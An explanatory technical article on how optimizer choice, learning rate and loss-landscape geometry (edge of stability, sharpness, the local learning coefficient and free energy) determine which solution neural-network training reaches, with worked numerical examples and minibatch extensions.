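# Edge of Stability, Optimizer Choice and Loss Geometry: What Decides the Solution a Neural Network Reaches

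## What does it mean for landscape geometry or training dynamics to decide the outcome?

A neural network is a function with adjustable parameters, from a handful in a toy example to trillions in the largest language models. Training adjusts the parameters to make the network's outputs match a set of examples. The training loss is the average mismatch over those examples, and the loss landscape is this loss as a function of all the parameters. Each point in the landscape is one setting of the parameters, and its height is the loss at that setting.

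A large network has many parameter settings with nearly the lowest possible loss, and two of them can give different outputs on inputs outside the training data. Researchers disagree about what determines which one a training run reaches. Some point to the loss landscape, meaning how low the loss is in a region and how much volume the region occupies. Others point to the training procedure, meaning the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the parameters), its step size and the starting point. The question remains open partly because of the "edge of stability", a regime in which the largest curvature of the loss around the network's current parameters hovers near two divided by the step size while the loss keeps falling. In this regime, the step size, which is part of the training procedure, sets the curvature of the landscape at the point training has reached.

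### The landscape and the methods that descend it

Nearly all training uses the gradient, the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter. The gradient points uphill, so gradient descent steps the other way. The factor η that scales the step is the learning rate, or step size. The common methods differ in what they do to the gradient *g* before they take the step:

| Method | Update |
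|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $w \leftarrow w - \eta g$, with $g = \nabla L(w)$ on all the training data |
| Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | the same, with $g$ from a small random part of the data |
| SGD with momentum | $m \leftarrow \mu m + g$, then $w \leftarrow w - \eta m$ |
| Adam | $m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1) g$ and $v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2) g^2$, then $w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \hat m / (\sqrt{\hat v} + \delta)$ |
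| Muon | $M \leftarrow \mu M + G$, then $W \leftarrow W - \eta\, U V^\top$, where $M = U \Sigma V^\top$ |

Here *w* stands for all the parameters and *L* for the training loss. Full-batch training, the first row, takes too much computation on large datasets, so practitioners estimate the gradient from a small random sample, called a minibatch, which makes the steps noisy. Momentum keeps a decaying sum of past gradients (μ lies between 0 and 1), which lengthens the steps along directions where successive gradients have the same sign.

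Adam also keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient, and divides the parameter's step by the square root of that average. The hats in the table mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two parameters have gradients 10 and 0.1, gradient descent moves the first a hundred times as far as the second, while Adam's first step moves both by η.

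Muon, introduced by Jordan, Jin and colleagues in *Muon* (2024), does something similar for whole matrices of weights. Any matrix factors into a rotation, a set of stretches and another rotation (UΣVᵀ in the table). Muon drops the stretches from the momentum matrix, so a weak direction gets as large a step as a dominant one. It approximates the result, UVᵀ, with a few rounds, typically five, of the Newton–Schulz iteration, as *NorMuon* (2025) describes. Muon updates only the two-dimensional weight matrices of hidden layers. The remaining parameters are updated by AdamW, a variant of Adam that shrinks the weights separately and, according to *MeqMuon* (2026), is widely used to pretrain language models.

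*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) describes such methods as taking a step along the gradient, which may first be multiplied by a matrix $P$, the preconditioner. In Adam, $P$ is diagonal and rescales each parameter's update separately. In Muon, $P$ is the full matrix $(MM^\top)^{-1/2}$, which multiplies the momentum $M$. All the methods in the table minimize the same loss function $L$, so switching from SGD to Muon changes the path that training takes across the landscape but not the landscape itself.

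### Why so many solutions fit equally well

Near a minimum, the slopes of the loss are close to zero, and the second derivatives describe its local shape. The Hessian is the matrix of these second derivatives. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which the slope along parameter *i* changes as parameter *j* changes. The Hessian's eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest eigenvalue is the sharpness, and an eigenvalue of zero means the loss is flat to second order in that direction.

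Trained networks have many flat directions, partly because different parameter settings can compute the same function. A ReLU unit, a common building block, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling the weights going into it and halving the weights coming out does not change the network's behavior. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a conversation with Filan, the mathematician Daniel Murfet calls this kind of symmetry generic and rather boring, since every ReLU network has it everywhere. The interesting flatness differs from solution to solution. For example, Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety* that if all the weights leaving a hidden unit are zero, the weights entering it can take any value. A solution that leaves units idle therefore has more freedom in its weights than one that uses them all.

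Many solutions also compute different functions and agree only on the training data. Levine cites a result by Zhang and colleagues that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* parameters can fit any labeling of *n* points in *d* dimensions. Large networks do reach zero training error on random labels. Low training loss alone therefore hardly constrains what a network does on other inputs.

For example, a network with two parameters, *a* and *b*, might compute *abx* from an input *x* and be trained to return *x*, with loss ½(*ab* − 1)². Every point on the curve *ab* = 1 has zero loss and computes the same function. The Hessian on the curve has eigenvalues 0 (along the curve) and *a*² + *b*² (across it), so the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue, is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). Gradient descent cannot settle where the sharpness exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate. With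 η = 0.1 this limit is 20, so a run can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1).

### Volume, the learning coefficient and free energy

The geometry-first account starts from a count of parameter settings. Take a solution *w*\*, allow an excess loss of ε, and measure the volume V(ε) of the nearby settings whose loss stays within that allowance. As ε goes to zero the volume shrinks according to a power law,

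$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

in some cases with an extra logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and its version around one particular solution is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, illustrate it with two losses in two parameters. For *w*₁² + *w*₂², an ordinary bowl, λ is 1, and a tenfold tighter allowance leaves a tenth of the area. For *w*₁²*w*₂⁴ it is ¼, and the same tightening still leaves more than half. A low λ means plenty of room.

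If the loss has positive curvature in all *d* parameter directions at a minimum, λ equals *d*/2. Each completely flat direction lowers λ by a half. In Murfet's example, a loss that looks locally like a sum of ten squares has λ = 5, and one that depends on only eight of the ten parameters has λ = 4. In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) therefore treat 2λ as the effective number of parameters near a solution. This number can be far below the nominal count and need not be whole.

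Sharpness and λ are different quantities. Where the loss is a sum of squares with curvatures *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the volume of near-solutions is proportional to ε^λ divided by the square root of the product of the curvatures. The exponent λ depends only on the number of curved directions, so the size of the curvatures changes only the constant factor. In the two-parameter example, λ is ½ all along the curve, but the band of near-solutions is about seven times narrower around (10, 0.1) than around (1, 1), however small ε becomes. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the related point in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* that the largest Hessian eigenvalues don't measure flat directions.

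But the clean separation holds only in the limit. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) consider a one-parameter loss *c*²*w*² + *w*⁴ with *c* small. At loss levels well above *c*⁴, the quartic term dominates and the effective λ is ¼. Well below *c*⁴, the quadratic term dominates and the effective λ is ½. A real network has finite data and finite training, so its loss level is also finite, and the effective λ at that level can differ from the limiting one.

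To estimate the LLC of a trained network, Lau and colleagues start at the solution and run minibatch gradient descent with added random noise and a pull back towards the start. The estimate is the average increase in loss over its starting value during the run, multiplied by *n*/log *n*, where *n* is the number of data points.

Volume matters to a Bayesian because Bayesian learning keeps every parameter setting in play and weights each one. The Bayesian posterior multiplies a prior φ(*w*), the weight a setting had before any data, by how well the setting fits the data:

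$$p(w) \propto \varphi(w)\, e^{-nL(w)}.$$

This reading needs a loss that is an average negative log-probability, as the usual cross-entropy loss is. With 10,000 data points, a setting whose loss is higher by 0.001 gets *e*⁻¹⁰ of the weight. Settings within about 1/*n* of a region's lowest loss therefore count nearly in full, and the rest count for little. The total weight of the region is then roughly *e*^(−*nL*) times the volume V(1/*n*), which is *e*^(−*nL*) *n*^(−λ). Minus the logarithm of that weight is the region's free energy:

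$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n.$$

Sumio Watanabe, who founded singular learning theory, proved the precise version, which adds a log log *n* term and a remainder that stays bounded as *n* grows. The region with the lowest free energy holds most of the posterior weight.

The two terms pull against each other. Suppose region A has a loss of 0.0100 and λ = 20, and region B fits slightly better, with a loss of 0.0095, but has λ = 30. If both losses stay the same as data accumulate, the free energies come out as follows:

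| Data points *n* | Free energy of A | Free energy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 284 | 371 |
| 250,000 | 2,749 | 2,748 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,276 | 9,914 |

At 10,000 data points, A's free energy is lower by 87, which makes its posterior weight about 10³⁸ times that of B despite its worse fit. B's loss is lower by 0.0005 per data point, but its extra complexity adds 10 log *n* to its free energy, so the two regions are equal when *n* = 20,000 log *n*, just under 250,000. Hoogland and colleagues describe this kind of sudden shift from a simpler region to a more accurate one as the model for stagewise learning. The example is accurate only to leading order, and the omitted terms include the curvatures. The sevenfold difference in width above changes the free energy by only 2, but region B has 60 effective parameters, and small contributions from each could add up to something comparable with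 87.

The solution with more posterior probability is not always the better predictor. In Watanabe's theory, the expected error of Bayesian prediction on fresh data exceeds the best achievable error by λ/*n*. If the two losses in the example also hold on fresh data, B would predict better than A from about 20,000 data points onward, long before it has most of the posterior probability.

The free energy of a region depends on the data, the architecture, the prior and the number of data points, *n*. The formula does not include the optimizer, learning rate, batch size, momentum, starting point or length of training. Murfet says in the interview that the step from Bayesian learning to SGD lacks rigorous justification, and Levine lists it as a central open question.

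### Three positions

The two sides have separate origins. Watanabe and his students developed singular learning theory over about two decades as a branch of Bayesian statistics. A model is "singular" when different parameters can give the same output, so it lacks the isolated, bowl-shaped minimum of classical statistics. Murfet and colleagues brought the theory to deep learning in a 2020 paper that checks that standard ReLU networks are singular but leaves the fit with actual training practice to future work. In *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024), Watanabe writes that singularities lower the free energy and the generalization loss if one uses Bayesian statistics.

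The other side comes from the literature on implicit bias, a preference among equally good solutions that comes from the training method rather than the stated loss. Pascanu and colleagues trace one strand to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who argued in 1997 that flat minima generalize better. According to this argument, the noise in stochastic gradients keeps training out of narrow minima. Another strand holds that gradient descent with small initial weights ends at solutions with small weights, because it finds a minimum near where it began. Later work attributed implicit regularization to full-batch gradient descent as well, which has no sampling noise. Pascanu and colleagues conclude from this history that the choice of optimizer affects the kind of solution training reaches as well as how fast it gets there.

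Some notation helps to state the disagreement exactly. Let P(R) be the probability, over random starting points and minibatch orders, that a given training method ends in region R, and write

$$P(R) \propto s(R)\, e^{-F(R)},$$

where *s*(R) stands for whatever the method contributes beyond the posterior weight. The equation by itself commits nobody to anything, since some *s* makes it true of any method that can end only where the posterior has weight. The positions are claims about *s*.

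If landscape geometry decides the outcome, *s* is about the same for every region and every reasonable method. A tenfold change in the learning rate, or a switch from SGD to Adam, should change how long training takes but not the distribution of final regions. In the worked example, nearly every run on 10,000 data points should end in A, whatever the optimizer. This view resembles the volume hypothesis, the claim that among networks that fit the training data, those that generalize well fill most of the parameter volume. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) connects a strong form of that hypothesis to the power law for V(ε).

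**Geometry ranks the regions and the training method selects among them.** In this case, *s* differs between methods and can be zero for a region that a method cannot reach or stay in, but the free energy still predicts which of the remaining regions a run ends in. If A were so sharp that a run with η = 0.1 could not remain there, raising the learning rate to 0.1 would send runs to the accessible region with the next-lowest free energy. Changing the optimizer should also shift the outcome, in a way that is predictable from the landscape and the optimizer's stability limits together. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) provides one mechanism for such a ranking by showing that an idealized noisy gradient descent, moving along the set of zero loss, is pulled towards regions of lower λ.

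**Dynamics alone decide the outcome.** On this view, once the optimizer, its settings and the starting point are known, the free energy adds nothing to the forecast. Changing the learning rate or the optimizer should change the solution with no regular relation to λ: two optimizers might reach the same loss and the same λ with different functions, or one of them might reliably end in a region of higher free energy. Dynamics can outweigh the factor of 10³⁸ in favor of A, although *s* would have to favor B by an even larger factor. A run that starts near B and has no downhill route to A ends in B, however much volume A has.

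Measurements of λ alone cannot distinguish between the last two views. When Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger momentum all lowered the estimated LLC and raised test accuracy, while most of the training losses fell to almost zero. This is evidence against the view that the training method affects only speed. But it is consistent with both of the other explanations, that large steps select among regions the landscape ranks, or that they lower the LLC for reasons unrelated to volume.

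*Same Error, Different Function* (2026) describes the optimizer as an implicit prior. A prior that is positive everywhere adds only a term to the free energy that does not grow with the dataset size *n*, while the gaps in free energy between regions of different loss or different λ keep widening. An optimizer that acted like such a prior would therefore have less influence as *n* grew, but one that kept runs out of a region entirely would keep its influence at any *n*.

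## Why does gradient descent hold its sharpness near two over the learning rate?

Consider a loss with one parameter and the shape of a bowl, $L(x) = \tfrac12 a x^2$. Its curvature is $a$ everywhere and its slope at $x$ is $ax$, so gradient descent moves $x$ to $x - \eta a x$. Every step multiplies the distance from the minimum by the same number:

$$x_{t+1} = (1 - \eta a)\,x_t.$$

With a learning rate η of 0.01, the outcome depends on the curvature as follows:

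| Curvature *a* | Factor per step | Motion of *x* |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | approaches the minimum from one side |
| 150 | −0.5 | jumps across the minimum each step, and still approaches it |
| 200 | −1 | bounces between the same two points forever |
| 210 | −1.1 | bounces outward, 117 times as far out after 50 steps |

The border lies where the factor is −1, at $a = 2/\eta$, which is 200 here. With many parameters, a quadratic loss splits into separate one-dimensional bowls along the eigenvectors of the Hessian, so the run diverges if any eigenvalue exceeds 2/η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a bowl whose eigenvalues are 20 and 1. At η = 0.09 the run converges. At η = 0.11 the limit is about 18, and the run diverges along the steeper direction while still converging along the other.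 With the momentum rule in the table of methods above, the limit becomes (2 + 2μ)/η, or 380 at η = 0.01 and μ = 0.9.

Textbook analyses of gradient descent therefore assume that the sharpness stays below 2/η throughout training, in which case the loss falls at every step. Neural networks routinely violate this assumption and still train successfully.

### The rise to the limit

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 200 units, on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using all of them to compute each gradient. With a squared-error loss and a very small learning rate of 2/600, the sharpness dipped briefly, then rose until the network reached 99% training accuracy. It stayed below its limit of 600 throughout. They named the rise progressive sharpening.

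At η = 0.01 the sharpness reached the limit of 200 partway through training. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the top eigenvector (the direction of greatest curvature), a little further each time, as the bowl calculation predicts. For about 215 steps the swings were too small to affect the loss noticeably, and then the loss spiked. It came back down, whereas on a true quadratic it would have kept climbing, and it kept falling over hundreds more steps, with frequent short rises.

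They repeated the experiment over a range of learning rates with both squared-error and cross-entropy losses. Whenever the sharpness reached 2/η, it stopped rising and stayed at or just above that value. The excess was tiny for squared error and somewhat larger for cross-entropy. With momentum, the sharpness levelled off at the shifted limit instead. With cross-entropy, the sharpness drops below 2/η late in training, because the second derivative of the loss becomes tiny once the network classifies its examples by a wide margin.

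A small enough learning rate keeps the sharpness below two over the learning rate throughout training, but training is slow. With cross-entropy, the small network needed 3,700 steps at such a rate and 1,000 at a larger one. The slowdown is worse for standard architectures. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues also trained a VGG, a deep convolutional image classifier, by gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitesimal. Its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2227.6. A fixed learning rate would have to be below about 0.0009 to keep the sharpness under the limit along that whole path.

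One further experiment shows that the learning rate keeps the sharpness from rising. Gradient descent ran at η = 2/200 until the sharpness had settled near 200, and at step 6,000 the learning rate was cut to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped at 300. If 200 had been the natural curvature of that part of the landscape, the smaller learning rate would not have changed it.

### How the swings lower the sharpness

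The quadratic picture predicts the swings correctly and then predicts divergence, which does not happen. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Self-Stabilization*, found the missing piece in the next term of the expansion. A quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, whereas the curvature of a real loss changes from place to place. Let *u* be the top eigenvector and *S*(*w*) the sharpness, and suppose that a swing has displaced the weights from *w* by a distance *x* along *u*. The gradient there is approximately

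$$\nabla L(w + xu) \approx \nabla L(w) + x\,S(w)\,u + \tfrac12 x^2\,\nabla S(w).$$

The term in $x$ changes sign with each swing and produces the back-and-forth motion. The term in $x^2$ is a multiple of the gradient of the sharpness, and it does not cancel because it has the same sign on both sides of the valley. Since gradient descent steps against the gradient, every swing also includes a small step towards lower sharpness, with an effective step size of $\tfrac12\eta x^2$, even though the update rule does not measure curvature.

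Two equations then describe the behavior near the limit. Let *y* be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η:

$$x_{t+1} \approx -(1 + \eta y_t)\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} \approx y_t + \eta\left(\alpha - \tfrac12\beta x_t^2\right).$$

Here $\alpha = -\nabla L\cdot\nabla S$ measures how fast ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of $\nabla S$. The two quantities chase each other through four stages:

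1. While the swings are small, the sharpness rises by ηα per step.
2. Once it passes 2/η, *y* is positive and the swings grow exponentially.
3. When the size of the swing exceeds $\sqrt{2\alpha/\beta}$, the squared term outweighs α and the sharpness falls.
4. When it drops below 2/η, the swings die down, and the sharpness starts to rise again.

After a change of variables, these are the Lotka–Volterra equations, the standard predator-prey model, with the swings as the predator and the sharpness as the prey.

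The two-parameter network from the previous section, with loss ½(*ab* − 1)², permits an exact check. One step of gradient descent multiplies *a*² − *b*² by exactly 1 − η²*r*², where *r* = *ab* − 1 is the error. An error of either sign therefore brings *a*² and *b*² closer together, which lowers the sharpness *a*² + *b*² on the curve of solutions. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. Suppose a run starts beside the curve where the sharpness is 20.3, with an error of 0.01. The error alternates in sign and grows by about 3% per step, to roughly 0.2. By then the sharpness has dropped to 20, so the error starts to shrink, and the run settles on the curve at a sharpness near 19.7. The loss is already at its minimum there, so α is zero and the sharpness stays down. In a network with loss still to remove, α is usually positive and the cycle starts again.

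Gan (2026), in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, proves a more general version of the toy result. When the minimizers of the loss form a smooth surface, the weights swing across the surface and drift along it towards lower sharpness. The theorem covers runs that begin near the surface with η exactly at the limit, and it needs a condition on the third and fourth derivatives that keeps the swings from growing indefinitely. It also requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction that leaves the surface. This last assumption matters for the geometry-first account because it makes the number of curved directions, and so the learning coefficient λ, the same all over the surface. The drift is therefore between solutions with the same λ. In the two-parameter example, the weights drift towards the wider part of the band of near-solutions, which a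 comparison of volumes would also favor. But the instability causes this drift. With a learning rate of 0.01, a run would converge at a sharpness of 20.3 and stay there, however much more volume lay further along the curve.

What do the cycles add up to over a long run? Damian and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, gradient descent stays close to the path of a different algorithm, which solves

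$$\min_w L(w) \quad\text{subject to}\quad S(w) \le 2/\eta.$$

This second algorithm takes an ordinary gradient step and then projects back into the region where the sharpness is within the limit. The gap between the two paths is of the order of $\sqrt{2\alpha/\beta}$, up to logarithmic factors. In effect, the weights make progress in all the directions that do not raise the sharpness, and the swings cancel the rest of the movement. Among other things, the proof assumes progressive sharpening (α is positive along the constrained path) and only one eigenvalue near the limit.

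### The averaged path

Real training runs often have several eigenvalues at the limit at once. In a small Vision Transformer (a transformer that classifies images) trained at η = 0.01, the first eigenvalue reached the limit of 200 around step 2,900 and the next around step 3,600. The swings along different eigenvectors then interact, and the motion is often chaotic. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) derives an equation for the average path instead of following each swing.

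Averaging the gradient formula over many swings removes the term in *x*, since the swings to either side cancel. The term in *x*² survives. If σ² is the average of *x*², the averaged weights follow

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac12\sigma^2(t)\,\nabla S(w)\right].$$

The size of the swings is still unknown at this point. Cohen, Damian and colleagues fix it by requiring that the sharpness stay at 2/η once it has arrived there, as the experiments show it does. Only one value satisfies this requirement:

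$$\sigma^2 = \frac{2\,\langle \nabla S, -\nabla L\rangle}{\lVert\nabla S\rVert^2}.$$

In the notation of the four stages, σ² is 2α/β, the squared swing at which the sharpness stays constant. Substituting this value back gives gradient flow without the component that would push the sharpness over the limit. When the limit does not constrain the sharpness, σ² is zero and the equation is plain gradient flow. With several unstable directions, σ² becomes a covariance matrix, found at each moment by solving a small optimization problem.

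In this description, the learning rate sets both the speed of travel and the boundary of the permitted region, but only the boundary affects the route. A larger η moves the run faster and confines it to a smaller part of the landscape. Two runs from the same starting point with different learning rates follow nearly the same route until one of them meets its boundary.

This makes the idea of selection precise, at least for full-batch training. The landscape and η define the region, and the slope of the loss and the starting point determine the route inside it. The volume of near-solutions does not appear in the equation, so it can affect which region a full-batch run ends in only through the distribution of starting points or how many of them lead to each region.

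The equation fits small networks well. Cohen, Damian and colleagues tested it on six architectures, including convolutional networks, the Vision Transformer and an LSTM. The real weights stayed close to the predicted ones over long runs, but moved far from those of plain gradient flow once sharpness reached 2/η. The equation also correctly predicted the variance of the swings along each unstable direction. This is stronger evidence for the equation than sharpness staying near 2/η, which they had built into it.

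The equation also explains the peculiar loss curves. As the weights swing between the walls of a valley, the loss is higher than on the floor between them. The equation gives this difference as the total variance of the swings divided by η. Cohen, Damian and colleagues prove that the loss never rises along the averaged path the equation describes. The short-term jumps in the training curve come from changes in the size of the swings.

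The derivation is informal, and the fit gets worse as η increases and after large spikes in the loss. It also gets worse more often with cross-entropy than with squared error. Solving the equation takes far more computation than ordinary training, so the tests used small networks and datasets.

The same averaging works for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. Here the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, after rescaling by each parameter's step size, hovers around its limit of 2. Oscillations bring it down by lowering the curvature, as in gradient descent, and by enlarging the gradients, which raises the running average of squared gradients and shortens the steps. The averaged equation tracked RMSProp closely, though somewhat less well than it tracked gradient descent. It implies that RMSProp's step sizes adapt to the Hessian, although the algorithm only computes gradients. Raising η then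 has little direct effect on the step sizes, but it strengthens the push towards lower curvature, and the algorithm can take longer steps in flatter regions. When Cohen, Damian and colleagues removed the curvature term from the equation, the path entered sharper regions and the loss fell more slowly.

Since the averaged equation takes the ceiling as an input, it cannot explain why there is one. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, derives a model in which the ceiling comes out as a result. Its three variables are the center $\bar w$ of the swings, their direction *u* and their half-length *x*. The center follows the average of the gradients at the two ends of the swing, and *u* turns towards the top eigenvector. The length obeys

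$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \left(S(\bar w) - \frac{2}{\eta}\right)x.$$

The learning rate enters Marion's model only through the threshold 2/η. When the sharpness is above it, the swings lengthen, and the average of the two end gradients differs more from the gradient at the center. This difference pushes toward lower curvature. If *x* is exactly zero, the model reduces to gradient flow and the sharpness can rise without limit. In tests on networks that include a Vision Transformer, the model tracked gradient descent at least as faithfully as the averaged equation did. It also reproduced the first overshoot past 2/η and the damped oscillation after it, which the averaged equation smooths out. The derivation leaves out some higher-order interactions, and Marion does not claim that it holds for every loss. On a quadratic, the curvature is constant, so the swings cannot lead to lower curvature.

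### What drives the sharpness up

All these accounts explain why the sharpness stops at 2/η, but they assume that something keeps raising it. Learning-rate schedules and step sizes cannot cause the rise, because the VGG's sharpness increased more than 350-fold under gradient flow, where the steps are infinitesimal. The rate of rise, α, depends on the gradients of the loss and of the sharpness at the current weights, which are both properties of the loss landscape. But α is positive only at certain points, and the starting point and the descent direction determine which points a run visits.

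In the two-parameter network, how the sharpness changes during gradient flow depends on where training starts. From a point just off the origin with *a* = *b*, the sharpness starts at about 1, falls to ½, and then rises to 2 at the solution (1, 1). Cohen, Kaur and colleagues saw the same early dip in their networks. From (10, 0), on the same landscape, the sharpness stays at about 100 throughout. When the weights start small and balanced, both have to grow to fit the target, and larger weights make the output more sensitive to further changes, which raises the curvature. From (10, 0), a small change in *b* is enough to fit the target, so the sharpness hardly changes.

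How far the sharpness rises depends on the network, the task and the training procedure. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found less sharpening in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. In the limit of infinite width, under one standard scaling of the weights, the Hessian hardly changes during training, so no sharpening occurs. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) lists larger datasets and greater depth as factors that increase sharpening. Larger minibatches also increase it.

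Lowell (2022), in *There is a Singularity in the Loss Landscape*, attributes the rise in sharpness toward 2/η to the loss landscape. Lowell trained AlexNet and VGG-16, two convolutional image classifiers, on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent at learning rates from 0.003 down to 0.0001. Nine Hessian eigenvalues came near 2/η, one fewer than the number of image classes. At the smallest learning rate, the ninth always reached at least 69% of 2/η, and the tenth never exceeded 25%. On subsets of CIFAR-10 with fewer classes, the number of eigenvalues near 2/η was again one less than the number of classes.

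Lowell then separated each gradient into its part along the nine sharpest directions and the remainder, took a single step along each part, and measured the change in the loss:

| Network (ReLU units) and learning rate | Mean change, nine sharpest directions | Mean change, all other directions |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 0.003 | +0.0710 | −0.0256 |
| AlexNet, 0.001 | +0.0064 | −0.0014 |
| AlexNet, 0.0001 | −0.0012 | −0.0001 |

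At the larger learning rates, the sharp directions held most of the gradient but contributed nothing to learning on average, as expected if the swings along them cancel. In the last row, however, the sharp part lowered the loss by more than the remainder did, although its effect varied so much from step to step (a standard deviation of 0.0043) that the mean is unreliable.

Lowell tested how high the sharpness would go if the learning rate didn't limit it, by training AlexNets on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes and resetting the learning rate at every step to at most a quarter of the stability limit. With ReLU units, the peak sharpness rose in proportion to the number of training images, and a straight line accounted for 99.91% of the variation. With tanh units, a spike to about 30,000 one step into training hid this pattern for small subsets, but a later peak emerged as the subsets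 grew. Along the top eigenvector at the peak, the loss was shaped like a narrowing cusp. Lowell concludes that as the dataset grows, a singularity forms near which the gradient is unbounded, and that training moves towards it until the learning rate stops it.

Lowell's word has little to do with the singularities of singular learning theory, which are places where the loss is unusually flat in some directions. The conclusion also goes further than the measurements. Lowell acknowledges that a finite network with bounded weights and finite data has finite curvature. More data alone cannot make the gradient unbounded, because the gradient of an average loss cannot exceed the largest gradient from a single example. For a fixed network with bounded weights and inputs, that maximum has a bound that does not depend on the number of examples. A true singularity would need the network or its weights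 to grow too. The proportional rise over the sizes Lowell tested is still a solid observation, and it implies that the learning rate has to hold back more sharpness when there is more data.

Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, offers an explanation that does not depend on neural networks at all. For any smooth loss, the change over one step of length ‖*d*‖ is exactly

$$L(w_{k+1}) - L(w_k) = -\frac{\lVert d_k\rVert^2}{2}\left(\frac{2}{\eta} - r_k\right),$$

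where $r_k$ is an average of the curvature along the step. The loss goes down on a step when that curvature is below 2/η and up when it is above. Adding up all the steps of a run makes the intermediate losses cancel. If *E* is the sum of the squared step lengths, the average curvature, with each step weighted by its squared length, comes to

$$\frac{2}{\eta} - \frac{2\,(L_{\text{start}} - L_{\text{end}})}{E}.$$

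The loss can only fall by a finite amount, so if the weights keep moving and *E* keeps growing, the average curvature must approach 2/η. For example, if η is 0.01 and the loss falls by 2 in total, the average curvature is 196 once *E* reaches 1. On a smooth downhill path with hardly any curvature, though, *E* is only about 0.02 and the average is near zero.

Litman's result rules out runs in which the weights keep making large moves at a curvature well below 2/η while the loss stays bounded. It doesn't show that a run is forced towards 2/η from any starting point, as Litman describes it. On a bowl with curvature 50 and η = 0.01, for example, gradient descent converges, *E* stays finite, and the average curvature is 50 throughout, well below the limit of 200. Whether a network's weights will keep making large moves is again a question about progressive sharpening. The theorems also exclude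 ReLU networks unless one smooths the kinks, and Litman notes that they do not predict how long a run spends near the limit.

There are proofs of progressive sharpening in special cases. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) surveys results for two-layer linear networks and for regression models that are quadratic in their parameters. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that the sharpness of one tiny classifier rises at every step until it passes 2/η, for learning rates of at least 0.9 and a particular set of starting points. The sharpness rises because training moves the margins towards zero, where the logistic loss has more curvature. Its second derivative is greatest, at ¼, for an example on the decision boundary and less than 0.007 for one with a margin of 5. The same effect explains why sharpness falls late in training under cross-entropy, when the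 margins grow.

This work does not explain why ordinary deep networks behave this way. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they did not know why progressive sharpening occurs, and Gan still called its mechanism unresolved in June 2026. Gan also lists as open why the minima of practical networks satisfy the condition that keeps the swings bounded. A theory of progressive sharpening would have to predict, from the architecture and the data, how sharp a run would become if the learning rate did not limit it. No existing theory predicts the VGG's peak of 2227.6, or the slope of Lowell's line, without running the training.

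## Does the same limit govern minibatches, Adam and language models?

The limit of 2/η applies to plain gradient descent on the whole dataset. Minibatches and adaptive optimizers such as AdamW change both the limit and which curvature it applies to.

### Minibatches

Each minibatch has its own loss, gradient and Hessian. The full-batch Hessian is the average of the minibatch Hessians, so it doesn't show how much they differ, and those differences can make SGD unstable. Suppose a model has one parameter and two equally likely minibatches, whose quadratic losses have the same minimum but curvatures of 10 and 290. The full-batch curvature is 150. At η = 0.01 the limit is 200, so full-batch gradient descent converges, halving its distance from the minimum at each step. SGD multiplies the distance by 0.9 or by −1.9, depending on the batch. One step on each batch makes the distance 1.71 times as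 large, so the run diverges.

Real networks show the gap too. Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021), in *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, found that the sharpness in mid-training stayed well below 2/η at a batch size of 32 and came close to it at 2,048. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, looked for a quantity that does settle at 2/η under SGD, and proposed

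$$\text{batch sharpness} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_B\left[g_B^\top H_B\, g_B\right]}{\mathbb{E}_B\left[\lVert g_B\rVert^2\right]}.$$

Here $g_B$ and $H_B$ are the gradient and Hessian of minibatch *B*, and the averages run over random batches. The formula averages the curvature of each minibatch's loss along that minibatch's own gradient, giving more weight to batches with larger gradients. In the example, batch sharpness is about 290 because the steep batch has a much larger gradient. An explanatory post, Beneventano (2026), *Edge of (Stochastic) Stability made simple*, averages the same curvatures without the weights, which gives 150 in the example and does not reveal the instability.

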